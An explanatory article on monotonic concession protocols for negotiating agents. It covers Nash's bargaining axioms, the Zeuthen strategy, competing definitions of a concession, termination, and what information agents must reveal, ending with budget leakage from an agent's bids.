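# Monotonic concession protocols in negotiation: the concession rule, the information it requires, and how it compares with alternating offers

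## Deals, utilities and the origin of the protocol

A monotonic concession protocol is a set of rules for negotiating in rounds. In each round, a party either repeats its last offer or makes a concession, which it cannot later take back. The negotiation succeeds when one party's offer is at least as good for the other as the other's own latest offer, and it fails if no party concedes in a round. The idea comes from an economist's work on wage bargaining. The computer scientists Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989) gave the rules their standard form in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, for use by programs that negotiate on behalf of different owners. The main alternative is alternating offers, in which the parties take turns proposing, the other side accepts, rejects or counters, and neither has to concede.

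Endriss (2006) suggests in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* that most people probably picture negotiation this way, with each side opening with a proposal that favours itself and then conceding gradually. A duty to concede makes sense only if somebody can tell a concession from a mere change of offer, and that depends on how much the parties know about each other's preferences. Explaining why requires a few definitions.

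### Deals and what they are worth

Agents are the parties to a negotiation, whether people, firms or programs. A deal is a possible agreement between them. Each agent assigns every deal a number, called its utility, and prefers deals with higher utility. The conflict deal is the outcome if negotiation fails. By convention it has utility 0 for each agent, so a utility of 7 means a gain of 7 over no agreement.

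Suppose two agents have five deals to choose from.

| Deal | Utility to agent 1 | Utility to agent 2 | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| d2 | 9 | 4 | 36 |
| d3 | 7 | 6 | 42 |
| d4 | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| d5 | 2 | 9 | 18 |

A deal is individually rational if it leaves no agent worse off than conflict. All five deals in the table are individually rational, since every utility is above zero. A deal is Pareto optimal if no other deal is better for one agent without being worse for the other. A sixth deal worth (6, 5) would not be Pareto optimal, because both agents would prefer d3. The five in the table are all Pareto optimal, because agent 1's utility falls and agent 2's rises with each row down the table, so switching from one deal to another always leaves one agent worse off.

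The deals that meet both conditions form the negotiation set, which here contains all five. The conditions rule out poor agreements but do not resolve the agents' disagreement. Agent 1 wants d1, agent 2 wants d5, and neither condition favors either deal.

### The Nash product

The last column of the table gives the product of the two utilities, measured from the conflict deal. The product is highest at d3, with 7 × 6 = 42, followed by d4 with 40. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed that rational bargainers would settle where this product is largest, and derived the rule from a few general requirements on any acceptable solution. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, set out these requirements as four axioms.

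The first axiom is that the solution should not depend on the scale of each agent's utility. Utility has no natural unit, so doubling all of agent 1's numbers does not change what agent 1 wants. The products then become 40, 72, 84, 80 and 36, and d3 still has the largest. Choosing the deal with the largest sum of utilities would violate this axiom. In the original table d2, d3 and d4 tie at a sum of 13, but after the doubling d1 and d2 lead with 22 and d3 has 20.

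The second axiom, efficiency, is that the agents should not settle on a deal if another would be better for both. The third, symmetry, is that the two agents should get the same utility if the possibilities are the same for both. Nash took symmetry to express equal bargaining skill.

The fourth axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the most open to doubt. It requires that agents who would choose d3 from the full table still choose it when some of the other deals are removed. If d1 and d2 are removed, d3 becomes agent 1's best remaining deal, and agent 2 might fairly complain that it is no longer a compromise. Nash defends the axiom by arguing that two people who regard d3 as a fair bargain should be willing to agree beforehand not to pursue certain other deals, and that this agreement gives them no reason to change their minds about d3.

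The table can illustrate the proof. Nash assumes that the agents may also agree on a lottery between deals, and that each values a lottery at its average utility. A lottery that yields d3 with probability 3/4 and d4 with probability 1/4 is worth 6.5 to each agent, for a product of 42.25, slightly above that of d3 alone. Dividing everyone's utilities by 6.5, as the first axiom allows, moves the lottery to the point (1, 1). No deal in the table has utilities that add up to more than 13, so after the division no deal or lottery adds up to more than 2. Nash then encloses all the real possibilities in a larger, symmetric set, a square with one side along the line where the utilities sum to 2. In the square, symmetry requires equal utilities and efficiency requires the largest equal pair, which is (1, 1). The real possibilities lie inside the square and include (1, 1), so by the fourth axiom (1,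 1) is their solution too.

Lotteries matter in this argument because they guarantee that the largest product occurs at a single point. Without them, two deals can tie for the largest product. Nash also assumes that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes, which is true of few actual negotiations.

### Protocols, strategies and standards

Nash's rule picks out a deal but doesn't specify how the agents should reach it. They need a protocol for that, which determines which moves are legal, when negotiation ends and what the result is. A strategy is an agent's way of choosing among the legal moves. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, compare the protocol to the rules for moving the pieces in chess and the strategy to how a player chooses a move. If agent 1 has just offered d2, a monotonic concession protocol determines whether it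 may now offer d3 or go back to d1, while agent 1's strategy determines whether to offer d3 if that is legal.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, imagine representatives of several companies meeting to agree on how their machines will negotiate. The representatives can settle the protocol, but each company then programs its own agent, and nobody can compel it to use a particular strategy. The most the representatives can do is recommend a strategy that no company would have reason to abandon.

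Zlotkin and Rosenschein judge a mechanism, meaning a protocol together with its recommended strategy, by five standards. Efficiency requires that agreements waste no utility and, at minimum, that they be Pareto optimal. Every deal in the table meets this minimum, but a breakdown into conflict does not. Stability requires that no agent can gain by departing from the recommended strategy while the other follows it, a condition game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Simplicity requires that the mechanism need little computation and communication. Distribution requires that it work without a central decision maker, whose failure would bring down the whole system. Symmetry requires that it not favour an agent on irrelevant grounds, such as who manufactured it.

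These criteria can conflict, efficiency and stability in particular. A mechanism that is efficient only while everyone follows an unstable strategy offers a poor guarantee, since each designer has a motive to build an agent that uses a different one. *Bilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006), a set of lecture slides, adds fairness, a guarantee that no agent loses by taking part, and verifiability, which means that agents can check that everyone keeps to the rules. Verifiability matters a good deal for a ban on backtracking, which is of little use if nobody can detect a breach.

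### From wage disputes to software

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen analyzed wage bargaining in a chapter on economic warfare in *Problems of Monopoly and Economic Warfare* (1930). He treated a dispute as a series of decisions to concede or hold out, and argued that the side less willing to risk a breakdown would concede next.

Kuhn and colleagues recount that Nash wrote the first version of the bargaining paper as an undergraduate, for an elective course in international economics, without knowing that game theory existed. In the published version's example, Bill and Jack barter a book, whip, ball, bat, box, pen, toy, knife and hat. In the solution, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat in exchange for the pen, toy and knife. Bill's utility rises by 12 and Jack's by 5. The product of these gains is 60, and no other swap yields a higher product. The two utility scales have no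 common unit, so Bill's larger number doesn't mean that he gained more than Jack.

By 1950 there were two theories, one about how a dispute proceeds and the other about how it should end. In *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* (1956), John Harsanyi restated Zeuthen's theory in terms of modern utility and, according to Bishop's *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining* (1964), showed that it implies the same settlement as Nash's. This result is a large part of the case for concession rules, since it means that plain haggling can reach the deal with the highest Nash product. However, it holds for agents who decide on concessions in Zeuthen's way, and a rule against backtracking does not produce it alone.

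Nash had meanwhile suggested a more general plan, which game theorists now call Nash's program. It was to model the steps of a negotiation as moves in a larger game and work out what outcome rational play would produce. Monotonic concession and alternating offers are both candidates for such a model and can be compared on that basis.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein carried this work into computer science in 1989. Game theorists had mostly studied bargaining between fully informed agents over a continuous range of deals. Programs that divide up jobs have a finite list of deals and may have little information about each other, which lets them give each other false information. Zlotkin and Rosenschein kept Zeuthen's comparison of risks and Nash's product, and built an explicit protocol around them. According to Endriss, the names "Monotonic Concession Protocol" and "Zeuthen Strategy" come from their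 book *Rules of Encounter* (Rosenschein and Zlotkin, 1994), though the ideas are decades older. By 2006 the two-agent version had become what Endriss calls a textbook example.

### The postmen

In the 1989 paper's example, two agents meet at a post office, each with a bag of letters to deliver around town. Each must visit every address on its letters and return to the post office. Walking is the only effort counted, and an agent can carry any number of letters. Before they set out, the agents may exchange letters to shorten their rounds.

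A deal is any division of all the letters between the two. The conflict deal is the original division, in which each agent delivers its own bag. Utility is distance saved:

utility of a deal to an agent = length of its round alone − length of its round under the deal

In an example from Endriss, two agents each have letters for two addresses, one 2 units to the left of the post office and the other 1 unit to the right. Alone, each agent would walk 6 units, 4 for the left address and 2 for the right. If agent 1 takes all the letters for the left and agent 2 takes all those for the right, agent 1 saves 2 units and agent 2 saves 4, so the deal's utilities are (2, 4). Swapping the addresses gives (4, 2), and having one agent carry everything gives (0, 6) or (6, 0). These four pairs of utilities make up the negotiation set. The Nash product is 8 for each of the first two deals and 0 for the others,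 so the product rule leaves a tie. Tossing a fair coin between the tied deals gives each agent an expected saving of 3, for a product of 9.

The postmen can always cooperate without loss. Walking the two rounds one after the other delivers both bags, so the shortest combined round is never longer than the two separate rounds together. In the worst case, the agents keep their own letters. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that the negotiation set is never empty in this setting. The example does not cover the many negotiations in which one agent's actions interfere with the other's.

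The first half of the 1989 analysis also assumes that each agent maximises its expected utility, knows all the relevant facts, ignores past and future negotiations, and can verify that the other delivers the letters it promised to. The assumption about knowledge matters most, because an agent that cannot see into the other's bag cannot work out how far the other would walk alone, and so cannot tell which divisions of the letters belong to the negotiation set.

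## What counts as a concession

In every round after the first, a monotonic concession protocol requires comparing each agent's new offer with its last one. The new offer may be a concession, a repetition or a retreat, but not all published versions of the protocol define these categories the same way. In some negotiations the differences have no effect, while in others they determine whether the protocol allows an offer that pleases both sides. The reason is easier to see if we first assume that both agents know all the deals and both sets of utilities.

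### The rules for two agents

Endriss sets out the protocol as follows.

1. In the first round, both agents propose a deal at the same moment. Each may propose any deal it likes.
2. The agents have an agreement if at least one of them gets as much from the other's offer as from its own. They adopt the offer that passes this comparison. If both offers pass, they toss a coin.
3. Without an agreement, they make simultaneous offers again. Each agent either repeats its last offer or concedes, by proposing a deal that the other agent likes better than that last offer.
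4. If neither agent concedes in a round, the negotiation ends in conflict.

Agents 1 and 2 have utility functions u1 and u2, and their current offers are x1 and x2. They reach agreement when u1(x2) ≥ u1(x1) or u2(x1) ≥ u2(x2). When agent 1 replaces x1 with a new offer y, it concedes if u2(y) > u2(x1).

The five deals from the earlier table, worth (10, 2), (9, 4), (7, 6), (5, 8) and (2, 9), could produce this negotiation:

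| Round | Agent 1 offers | Agent 2 offers | Agent 1 gets from own / other's offer | Agent 2 gets from own / other's offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d1 | d5 | 10 / 2 | 9 / 2 |
| 2 | d2 | d5 | 9 / 2 | 9 / 4 |
| 3 | d2 | d4 | 9 / 5 | 8 / 4 |
| 4 | d3 | d4 | 7 / 5 | 8 / 6 |
| 5 | d3 | d3 | 7 / 7 | 6 / 6 |

The agents agree on d3 because agent 2 conceded in the last round. If agent 1 had moved to d4 while agent 2 repeated its offer, they would have agreed on d4. If both had repeated their offers, the negotiation would have ended in conflict, despite three earlier concessions and even though both agents preferred either offer to conflict. Under the protocol, negotiation ends the first time neither agent concedes, regardless of earlier concessions. Because offers are simultaneous, an agent that repeats its offer doesn't know whether the other will concede.

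### When the offers cross

When agents move simultaneously, they can also concede more than necessary. Suppose that after round 4 both agents concede, so that agent 1 offers d4 and agent 2 offers d3. Agent 1 now gets 7 from agent 2's offer and 5 from its own, and agent 2 gets 8 from agent 1's offer and 6 from its own, so each prefers the other's offer.

Under Endriss's rules, a coin toss decides between the two offers. In their 1989 version, Zlotkin and Rosenschein have the agents take the offer with the higher Nash product, and toss a coin only if the products are equal. Here the agents would take d3, whose product is 42 against 40 for the other offer. Compared with the coin toss, the 1989 rule gives agent 1 a certain 7 instead of an average of 6, and agent 2 a certain 6 instead of an average of 7. It also requires somebody to know both agents' utilities, which a coin toss does not. When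 Zlotkin and Rosenschein summarized the protocol in 1996, they mentioned only the coin toss.

Sometimes both offers have the same product. In an example from the 1989 paper, two postmen each have one letter for the same address. The negotiation set contains two deals, one for each postman carrying both letters. Each postman first proposes that the other carry them. If both then concede, each offers to carry them. The postman who carries the letters saves nothing, so both products are 0 and the postmen toss a coin under either version. Taking turns would keep the offers from crossing, but it would put the agent that has to move first at a disadvantage.

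### Two tests

Rule 3 uses an other-side test, under which an offer is a concession if the agent receiving it prefers it to the proposer's previous offer. In 1989 Zlotkin and Rosenschein instead used an own-side test, which counts an offer as a concession if the proposer likes it less than its own previous offer. Under their test, an agent's utility from its own offers may never rise, and conflict follows if both agents' utilities from their own offers stay the same for a round. In their 1996 summary, they put the same idea more plainly, writing that an agent may never demand more than it did before.

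The same move can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose agent 1's last offer was worth 8 to agent 1 and 3 to agent 2.

| Agent 1's next offer | Own-side test | Other-side test |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 5) | concession | concession |
| (6, 3) | concession | not a concession |
| (6, 2) | concession | not a concession |
| (8, 5) | not a concession | concession |
| (9, 5) | illegal | concession |
| (9, 2) | illegal | illegal |

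In the postmen example, the move from (8, 3) to (6, 3) could happen if agent 1 offers to deliver one more of agent 2's letters, to a house that agent 2 has to walk past anyway. Agent 1's round grows by 2 units, but agent 2's gets no shorter, so agent 2 has no more reason to agree than before. The move to (6, 2) passes the own-side test even though it makes the offer worse for both agents.

The opposite problem arises with the move from (8, 3) to (9, 5), which benefits both agents. The own-side test forbids it because agent 1 would be asking for more than before. The other-side test accepts it as a concession, although agent 1 has given up nothing.

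None of these disagreements can arise if every offer is Pareto optimal. To prove this in two steps, let x be agent 1's old offer and y its new one.

Suppose first that y passes the own-side test, so u1(y) < u1(x). If agent 2 did not prefer y to x, x would be better for agent 1 and at least as good for agent 2, so y would not be Pareto optimal. Agent 2 must therefore prefer y to x, which means y also passes the other-side test.

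Now suppose that y passes the other-side test, so u2(y) > u2(x). Because x is Pareto optimal, y cannot also be at least as good as x for agent 1. So agent 1 must like y less than x, and y passes the own-side test.

The first step requires the new offer to be Pareto optimal and the second requires the old one to be, so either half of the equivalence can fail without the other. The new offer (6, 3) is not Pareto optimal, because (8, 3) was available. In the move to (9, 5), the old offer is not Pareto optimal, and agent 1 should never have made it.

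Endriss calls the own-side test "egocentric", meaning that it uses only the proposer's own valuations, and accepts it as equivalent for two agents, assuming that nobody would propose a deal when another was better for one side and no worse for the other. The 1989 version makes this assumption a rule by allowing only offers from the negotiation set. If (9, 5) is a possible deal, neither (8, 3) nor (6, 3) is a legal offer. This restriction keeps poor deals out of the agreement and also means that a sacrifice by the proposer reliably shows a gain for the other agent.

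A third wording is common in teaching materials. In *Bargaining*, a set of slides for the textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, the agents again choose from the negotiation set, but each new offer need only be at least as good for the other agent as the last one. Allowing equally good offers makes no difference within the negotiation set, because two Pareto optimal deals that are worth the same to one agent must be worth the same to the other. If agents could choose any deal, however, one could switch between (8, 3) and (6, 3) forever, and if each switch counted as a concession, the negotiation would never end.

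When agents may propose deals off the Pareto frontier, the other-side test is the better of the two, since any concession that passes it at least benefits the other agent. But an agent could exploit it, because Endriss leaves the first offer free. The agent could open with a needlessly poor deal such as (8, 3), then avoid conflict for a round by making a concession that loses it nothing. Free choice also allows mistakes, since two agents that both proposed the inferior (6, 5) deal in the same round would be bound by it.

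Lopez-Carmona, Marsa-Maestre and colleagues (2011) point out in *A Region-Based Multi-Issue Negotiation Protocol for Non-Monotonic Utility Spaces* that when a negotiation covers several issues, many different offers may be worth the same to the agent making them. They add that the agent does best to choose the one the other side likes most. Such a move, like the one from (8, 3) to (8, 5) in the table, can change the course of a negotiation, but it does not count as a concession under the own-side test. The test has still been used in practice. Lopez-Carmona and colleagues describe an electronic commerce system, built by Choi and others in 2001, that generates offers with a genetic algorithm and rejects any candidate better than the previous offer.

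### Why the negotiation ends, and why nobody gets stuck

With a finite number of deals, the protocol always ends. Under the other-side test, each concession by agent 1 raises the value of its offer to agent 2, so agent 1 can never return to an earlier offer. If there are N deals, agent 1 can therefore concede at most N − 1 times, and the same limit applies to agent 2. Every round after the first either contains a concession or ends the negotiation, so the number of rounds is finite. Endriss proves termination along these lines. The protocol also ends under the own-side test, because the value of each agent's offer to itself can fall only a finite number of times.

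If all the deals lie on the Pareto frontier, the limit is lower. In the five-deal table, agent 1's offers move down the rows and agent 2's move up. The offers start at most four rows apart, and each concession closes the gap by at least one row, so they meet or cross after at most four concessions. The negotiation shown above took five rounds, which is the maximum.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's 1989 theorem guarantees that the negotiation ends, but not that the agents reach an agreement. It states that the agents will agree on a deal after a finite number of steps. "Deal" here must include the conflict deal, because Zlotkin and Rosenschein also note that agents following the protocol can run into conflict.

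A finite number of rounds can still be large. Payne (2013), in *Bargaining / Negotiation*, warns that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of tasks. Two postmen can divide 20 letters between them in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. Many of these divisions will fall outside the negotiation set, and agents that make larger concessions will finish much sooner, but the basic rules don't require them to do so.

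It remains to show that an agent willing to give way always has a legal concession available. Endriss calls a concession rule deadlock-free if, at any stage before agreement, at least one agent can make a concession. With two agents, both can. If they have not yet agreed, then agent 1 prefers its own offer x1 to x2, and agent 2 prefers x2 to x1. Agent 1 can therefore propose x2 itself. This is worse for agent 1 than its last offer and better for agent 2, so it passes both tests. Agent 2 can adopt x1 in the same way. (With three or more agents, some concession rules lose this property.)

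Adopting the other agent's offer also ends the negotiation immediately. If agent 2 repeats x2, the two proposals are identical and the agents have agreed. If agent 2 concedes in the same round, its new offer must, under the other-side test, be worth more to agent 1 than x2 was. Agent 1 will then accept it, and at most the tie rule has to choose between the two proposals. An agent willing to accept the other's terms can therefore always prevent conflict on its own, so the negotiation breaks down only if both agents refuse to accept the other's terms.

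The guarantee does not cover the size of the available concession. The postmen with letters for the same address have only two deals in their negotiation set, so the only way to concede is to give in completely. Endriss's slides informally describe each agent as choosing between "a small concession" and sticking to its proposal, but the formal rules set no minimum or maximum size.

### Minimum steps and deadlines

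The termination proof requires a finite number of possible deals. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 units of a good that they can split as finely as they like, and each agent's utility equals its share. Both begin by demanding 9. Each then lowers its demand by 1, then by 1/2, then by 1/4, and so on in successive rounds. Every offer passes both tests. But each agent's reductions always total less than 2, so each always demands more than 7, and together they demand more than the 10 units available. They therefore never reach agreement, and they never reach conflict because they concede in every round.

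A minimum step prevents this. If each concession must give the other agent at least 0.5 more than the previous offer, each one reduces the agents' combined demands by at least 0.5. Those demands initially total 18, which is 8 too many, so the agents can make at most 16 concessions before they agree.

Such a rule needs an exception for the final move. Suppose two agents are dividing 10, and agent 1 demands 6 while agent 2 demands 4.2. Their demands exceed the total by only 0.2, but to concede, agent 1 would have to lower its demand to 5.5, giving agent 2 more than it asked for. Agent 1 would do better to accept agent 2's offer and keep 5.8. Allowing an agent to adopt the other's latest offer, however small the step, avoids this problem and preserves the guarantee against deadlock.

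Small concession steps make negotiations long, but large ones can skip good compromises. With a minimum step of 5 in the five-deal table, agent 1's first offer after d1 would have to be worth at least 7 to agent 2. Agent 1 would have to go straight to d4, skipping d2 and d3, even though d3 has the highest Nash product.

Utility has no natural unit, so a concession step of 0.5 has no fixed size. Measuring the step in dollars or days avoids this problem. Sometimes the subject of the negotiation has a smallest unit, as money does in Jarque, Ponsatí and Sakovics's analysis of bargaining in continuous time. If a buyer and seller start at $10 and $20 and each concession must be at least a cent, they can make at most 1,000 concessions before their prices meet.

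The alternative to a minimum step is a deadline. Endriss suggests that an agent which fails to move within, say, a minute should count as having refused to concede. That deals with a program that never finishes calculating its next offer, a case the termination proof does not cover, but it does not stop the agents with the shrinking concessions, who answer promptly every time. A limit on the whole negotiation, such as a maximum number of rounds, would stop them. Even then, they could make token concessions until the last round, because only the minimum step requires concessions of any real size.

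### When price is the only issue

Much of this is simpler when a buyer and a seller negotiate only over price. The buyer prefers a lower price and the seller a higher one, so no price is better than another for both of them. Every price that both would accept is therefore Pareto optimal, and the two tests coincide. The concession rule then means only that the buyer cannot lower a bid and the seller cannot raise an asking price. They agree as soon as the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's.

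Suppose the item is worth $25 to the buyer and $8 to the seller, and that utility is measured in dollars. The buyer offers $10 and the seller asks $20. If the buyer raises its offer to $12, its gain from that offer falls from 15 to 13, while the seller's rises from 2 to 4. Any increase in the bid would have passed both tests, whatever the two valuations were, so a price rule doesn't need utilities. The 1989 tie rule, however, requires both valuations. If the buyer later offers $16 in the same round as the seller comes down to $15, the Nash products are 9 × 8 = 72 and 10 × 7 = 70, so the price would be $16. A coin toss or an agreement to split the difference would better match the simplicity of the rest of the protocol.

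Buyers may keep raising their offers even without a rule that requires it. *Non Monotonic Offers Bargaining Protocol* explains that when a buyer has offered $10 and the seller insists on $20, the buyer has reason to doubt that the seller will ever accept $10, so the buyer's next offer is higher. This reasoning assumes that the buyer expects the seller's valuation to stay the same until the bargaining ends. When valuations change, there may be a case for letting agents withdraw offers.

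With a single issue, the parties do not both have to make proposals. In *Ultimatum Concession Bargaining*, Felli, Güth and colleagues report an experiment based on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses it. In their version, proposers concede by raising their offers, and responders concede by lowering the smallest amount they will accept. Both kinds of concession are binding. The treatments differ in whether at least one player has to concede to avoid early conflict. If bargaining can continue after a round in which neither player concedes, the termination proof above no longer applies, and something else, such as a fixed number of rounds, has to end the bargaining.

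The price rule can fail when the parties negotiate a second issue, such as delivery time. Suppose the buyer first offers $10 for delivery in four weeks and then $12 for delivery in one week, and the faster delivery is worth $6 to the buyer. The buyer pays $2 more but is $4 better off under the new offer. If faster delivery costs the seller $5, the seller is $3 worse off, and the higher bid is a retreat under both tests. If it costs the seller only $1, the seller gains $1, and the same bid is a concession under the other-side test but illegal under the own-side test. Whether the bid passes the other-side test therefore depends on a cost that the buyer may have no way of knowing.

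## What agents must reveal, and what each can check

A buyer who raises a bid but asks for faster delivery may not know whether the new bid is a concession. The seller can tell, because the other-side test depends only on the seller's preferences. Making an offer and checking one therefore require different information, and how much the agents must reveal to each other depends on which of these tasks the protocol requires.

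### Four uses of information

Agents use information about preferences to make legal offers, check the other side's offers, detect agreement and compute a strategy. A ranking of the deals and conflict (no agreement) from best to worst is enough for most of these tasks. The rest require numerical utilities.

| Task | Whose preferences it takes | Ranking or numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Make a concession under the other-side test | The other agent's | Ranking |
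| Make a concession under the own-side test | The proposer's | Ranking |
| Choose an offer from the negotiation set | Both agents' | Ranking |
| Check a concession under the other-side test | The recipient's | Ranking |
| Check a concession under the own-side test | The proposer's | Ranking |
| Check that an offer is in the negotiation set | Both agents' | Ranking |
| Detect agreement | Each agent's own | Ranking |
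| Choose between crossed offers by coin toss | Nobody's | Neither |
| Choose between crossed offers by Nash product | Both agents' | Numbers |
| Follow the Zeuthen strategy | Both agents' | Numbers |

The agents' rankings of the outcomes are enough to determine whether a deal belongs to the negotiation set, because both conditions for membership only compare deals with each other or with conflict. The agents need numerical utilities if they may also propose lotteries, since valuing a lottery means averaging utilities. They also need them if the minimum concession is measured in utility.

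To detect agreement, each agent announces whether it likes the other's current offer at least as much as its own. Unless the two offers are identical, the other agent cannot confirm the announcement.

The Zeuthen strategy needs the most information, because agents must compare their willingness to risk conflict. An agent's willingness is what it would lose by accepting the other's offer, divided by what it would lose from conflict. Suppose an item is worth $25 to the buyer and $8 to the seller, the buyer bids $12 and the seller asks $18. Accepting the other's price would cost either of them $6. A breakdown would cost the buyer the $13 it would gain at its own bid, and the seller the $10 it would gain at its own asking price. The buyer should concede because its figure, 6/13 or 0.46, is lower than the seller's, 6/10 or 0.60. But if the item is worth only $20 to the buyer, the buyer's figure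 is 6/8, or 0.75, and the seller should concede.

Both versions of the buyer rank all prices below $20 in the same order and prefer any of them to no deal, so a ranking cannot distinguish them. Switching from dollars to cents makes no difference, because the unit cancels out. The recommended strategy depends on how far each offer's utility is above that of the conflict deal, so Endriss includes the conflict deal's utility in the general formula. An agent may therefore know enough to obey the protocol but not enough to follow the strategy.

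### Complete knowledge and the initial broadcast

Zlotkin and Rosenschein say they assumed complete knowledge in 1989 because offers had to come from the negotiation set. To tell whether an offer is in that set, an agent must know which letters the other has. Suppose a post office has one address 2 units to its left and another 1 unit to its right, and agent 1 has letters for both. Agent 1 offers to deliver everything on the right if agent 2 delivers everything on the left, a round trip of 4 units. If agent 2 also started with letters for both addresses, it would have walked 6 units alone, so the offer saves it 2 units and is legal. If agent 2 started with only a letter for the right, it would have walked 2 units alone, so the offer is illegal because it leaves agent 2 worse off than conflict by 2 units.

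Where this knowledge is missing, Zlotkin and Rosenschein add a "-1 phase" before step 0 of the negotiation. Both agents broadcast their lists of letters at the same time, so neither can adjust its list after seeing the other's, though either may still have reasons to send a false one. They then negotiate as if the lists were true.

The broadcast can be short because the postmen already share a map. Anyone with the map and both lists of addresses can compute each agent's utility from every possible deal, so the agents don't need to send a complete table of utilities. But either agent can then also compute the deal with the highest Nash product, so the rounds of concessions no longer help anyone find a good compromise.

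Sometimes the agents' goals are obvious, and only how much they value those goals is private. When two cars approach an intersection, their lanes show where each is going but not how much getting there matters to either driver. For such cases, Zlotkin and Rosenschein have each agent declare a worth, the highest cost it would bear to reach its goal. The agents again declare simultaneously, and the negotiation proceeds as if the declarations were true.

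The protocol then needs a rule for an agent that declares a worth below the cost of reaching its goal alone. Suppose each goal costs 6 alone, a joint plan achieves both for a total of 8, and both agents declare a worth of 5. These declarations lead to conflict under what Zlotkin and Rosenschein call the strict mechanism. Under their tolerant mechanism, the agents continue negotiating and can split the cost at 4 each. If 5 is the true worth, the strict mechanism prevents an agreement that would have helped both. The tolerant mechanism, however, can give agents more reason to understate their worth. Zlotkin and Rosenschein find the strict mechanism more stable and the tolerant one more efficient.

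### Who can check a concession

Endriss points out that checking an offer requires much less than complete knowledge. Under the other-side test, the recipient needs only its own utility function to tell whether it prefers the new offer to the last one. Even an agent that has misreported its preferences can check offers against its true ones.

The proposer has a harder task than the recipient because it must find an offer that the recipient prefers to the proposer's previous one. To do this, it needs information about the recipient's preferences, but the recipient can enforce the concession rule without revealing them.

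An outside observer can confirm that the agents made their offers simultaneously and see whether an offer changed, but usually can't tell whether the change was a concession. As Endriss notes, that would take accurate knowledge of the agents' utilities, which they may prefer to keep private or may report falsely. The gap matters when the agents disagree. Suppose agent 2 repeats its offer and denies that agent 1's new offer is any better. If agent 2 is telling the truth, neither agent has conceded and the negotiation is over. If it is lying, the negotiation should continue. A referee who sees only the offers cannot decide which. (Checking becomes harder still with more than two agents.)

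Under the own-side test, even the recipient cannot check a concession, because only the proposer knows whether it has given anything up. The recipient also cannot fully check the 1989 restriction to the negotiation set. It can tell whether an offer is better for itself than conflict, but not whether the offer is better for the proposer, or whether some other deal would suit both of them more. After the initial broadcast, the agents can check all of this, but only against the letters they have declared.

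Negotiation over price alone avoids these difficulties. Everyone knows that the buyer wants a lower price and the seller a higher one, so anyone who sees the buyer's last two bids can tell whether the buyer has conceded.

### A trade between two issues

Suppose the agents are dividing two goods, A and B, and each agent's utility is the sum of its shares, each multiplied by the weight it gives that good. Agent 1 gives A a weight of 0.7 and B a weight of 0.3. It first offers 80% of B to agent 2 and keeps the rest, which is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 to agent 1. It then offers 50% of A instead and keeps the other half of A and all of B, which is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65.

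| | Agent 2 gets 80% of B | Agent 2 gets 50% of A |
|---|---|---|
| Utility to agent 1 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Utility to agent 2, if its weights are 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Utility to agent 2, if its weights are 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Agent 1 has given something up, so the move passes the own-side test. If agent 2 cares more about B, however, it loses even more utility from the move than agent 1 does, and the two are further from agreement than before. If agent 2 cares mostly about A, its utility more than doubles. With a weight of a on A, agent 2 prefers the new offer when 0.5a > 0.8(1 − a), or when a is above 8/13 (about 0.62). Agent 1 can find out whether a is above that threshold only if agent 2 discloses it or agent 1 infers it.

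Agent 1 could safely have offered the last 20% of B while keeping all of A. That would have left agent 1 with 0.70 and made agent 2 better off under either set of weights. An offer that gives up more on one issue and takes nothing back on the others is always a concession, provided the other agent values that issue at all. Even an outside observer can check this, knowing only what each side wants more of.

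A protocol could require every concession to take this form, but that would rule out trades between issues, which are often the main source of gains. If agent 2's weights are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, giving it the rest of B raises its utility only from 0.16 to 0.20. Giving it half of A and none of B would raise its utility to 0.40, and would lower agent 1's utility by only 0.05 more.

Alternatively, agent 1 could ask agent 2 which of the two offers it prefers. A truthful answer reveals only whether agent 2's weight on A is above or below 0.62. But by changing the shares in the question, agent 1 can set this threshold anywhere and halve the remaining range each time. Five truthful answers can narrow the weight to a range of 1/32, or about 0.03.

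### What offers give away

If everyone knows that agent 1 obeys the own-side test, its move from giving up 80% of B to giving up half of A also reveals that it would rather keep all of A and a fifth of B than half of A and all of B. If w is agent 1's weight on A, this means that w + 0.2(1 − w) > 0.5w + (1 − w). Observers can therefore infer that w is above 8/13, or about 0.62, without agent 1 declaring it. Each further concession adds another such inequality, as does each failure to accept, which shows that an agent still prefers its own offer to the other's.

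Offers on a single issue can be just as revealing. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, describes a software agent buying health insurance for a customer with a budget of $3,000. A cryptographic proof keeps the insurer from learning the budget directly. The agent bids $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second raise is 0.4 times the first, and if the raises keep shrinking at that rate, the bids will level off at about $3,017, so the insurer can estimate the budget without breaking any encryption. Rani lists response times and the number of rounds as further clues.

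To measure the effect, Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000, in which buyers raised their bids by a formula:

bid in round t = opening bid + (budget − opening bid) × (t/T)^α

Here T is the maximum number of rounds and α sets how quickly the buyer concedes. Anyone who knows both can calculate the budget from the opening bid and one later bid. Three machine-learning models, trained on past negotiations, estimated the budget to within 5% of the full range in 82–83% of cases. Always guessing the average would succeed about 10% of the time. Real negotiators are less regular than this formula, so the models would probably estimate their budgets less accurately.

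As a defense, Rani added random noise to the bids, most of it in the early rounds. The models' accuracy fell to 33–40%, and the share of negotiations that succeeded fell from 97% to 90%. But the models had been trained only on bids without noise, and training on noisy bids might recover some of the lost accuracy.

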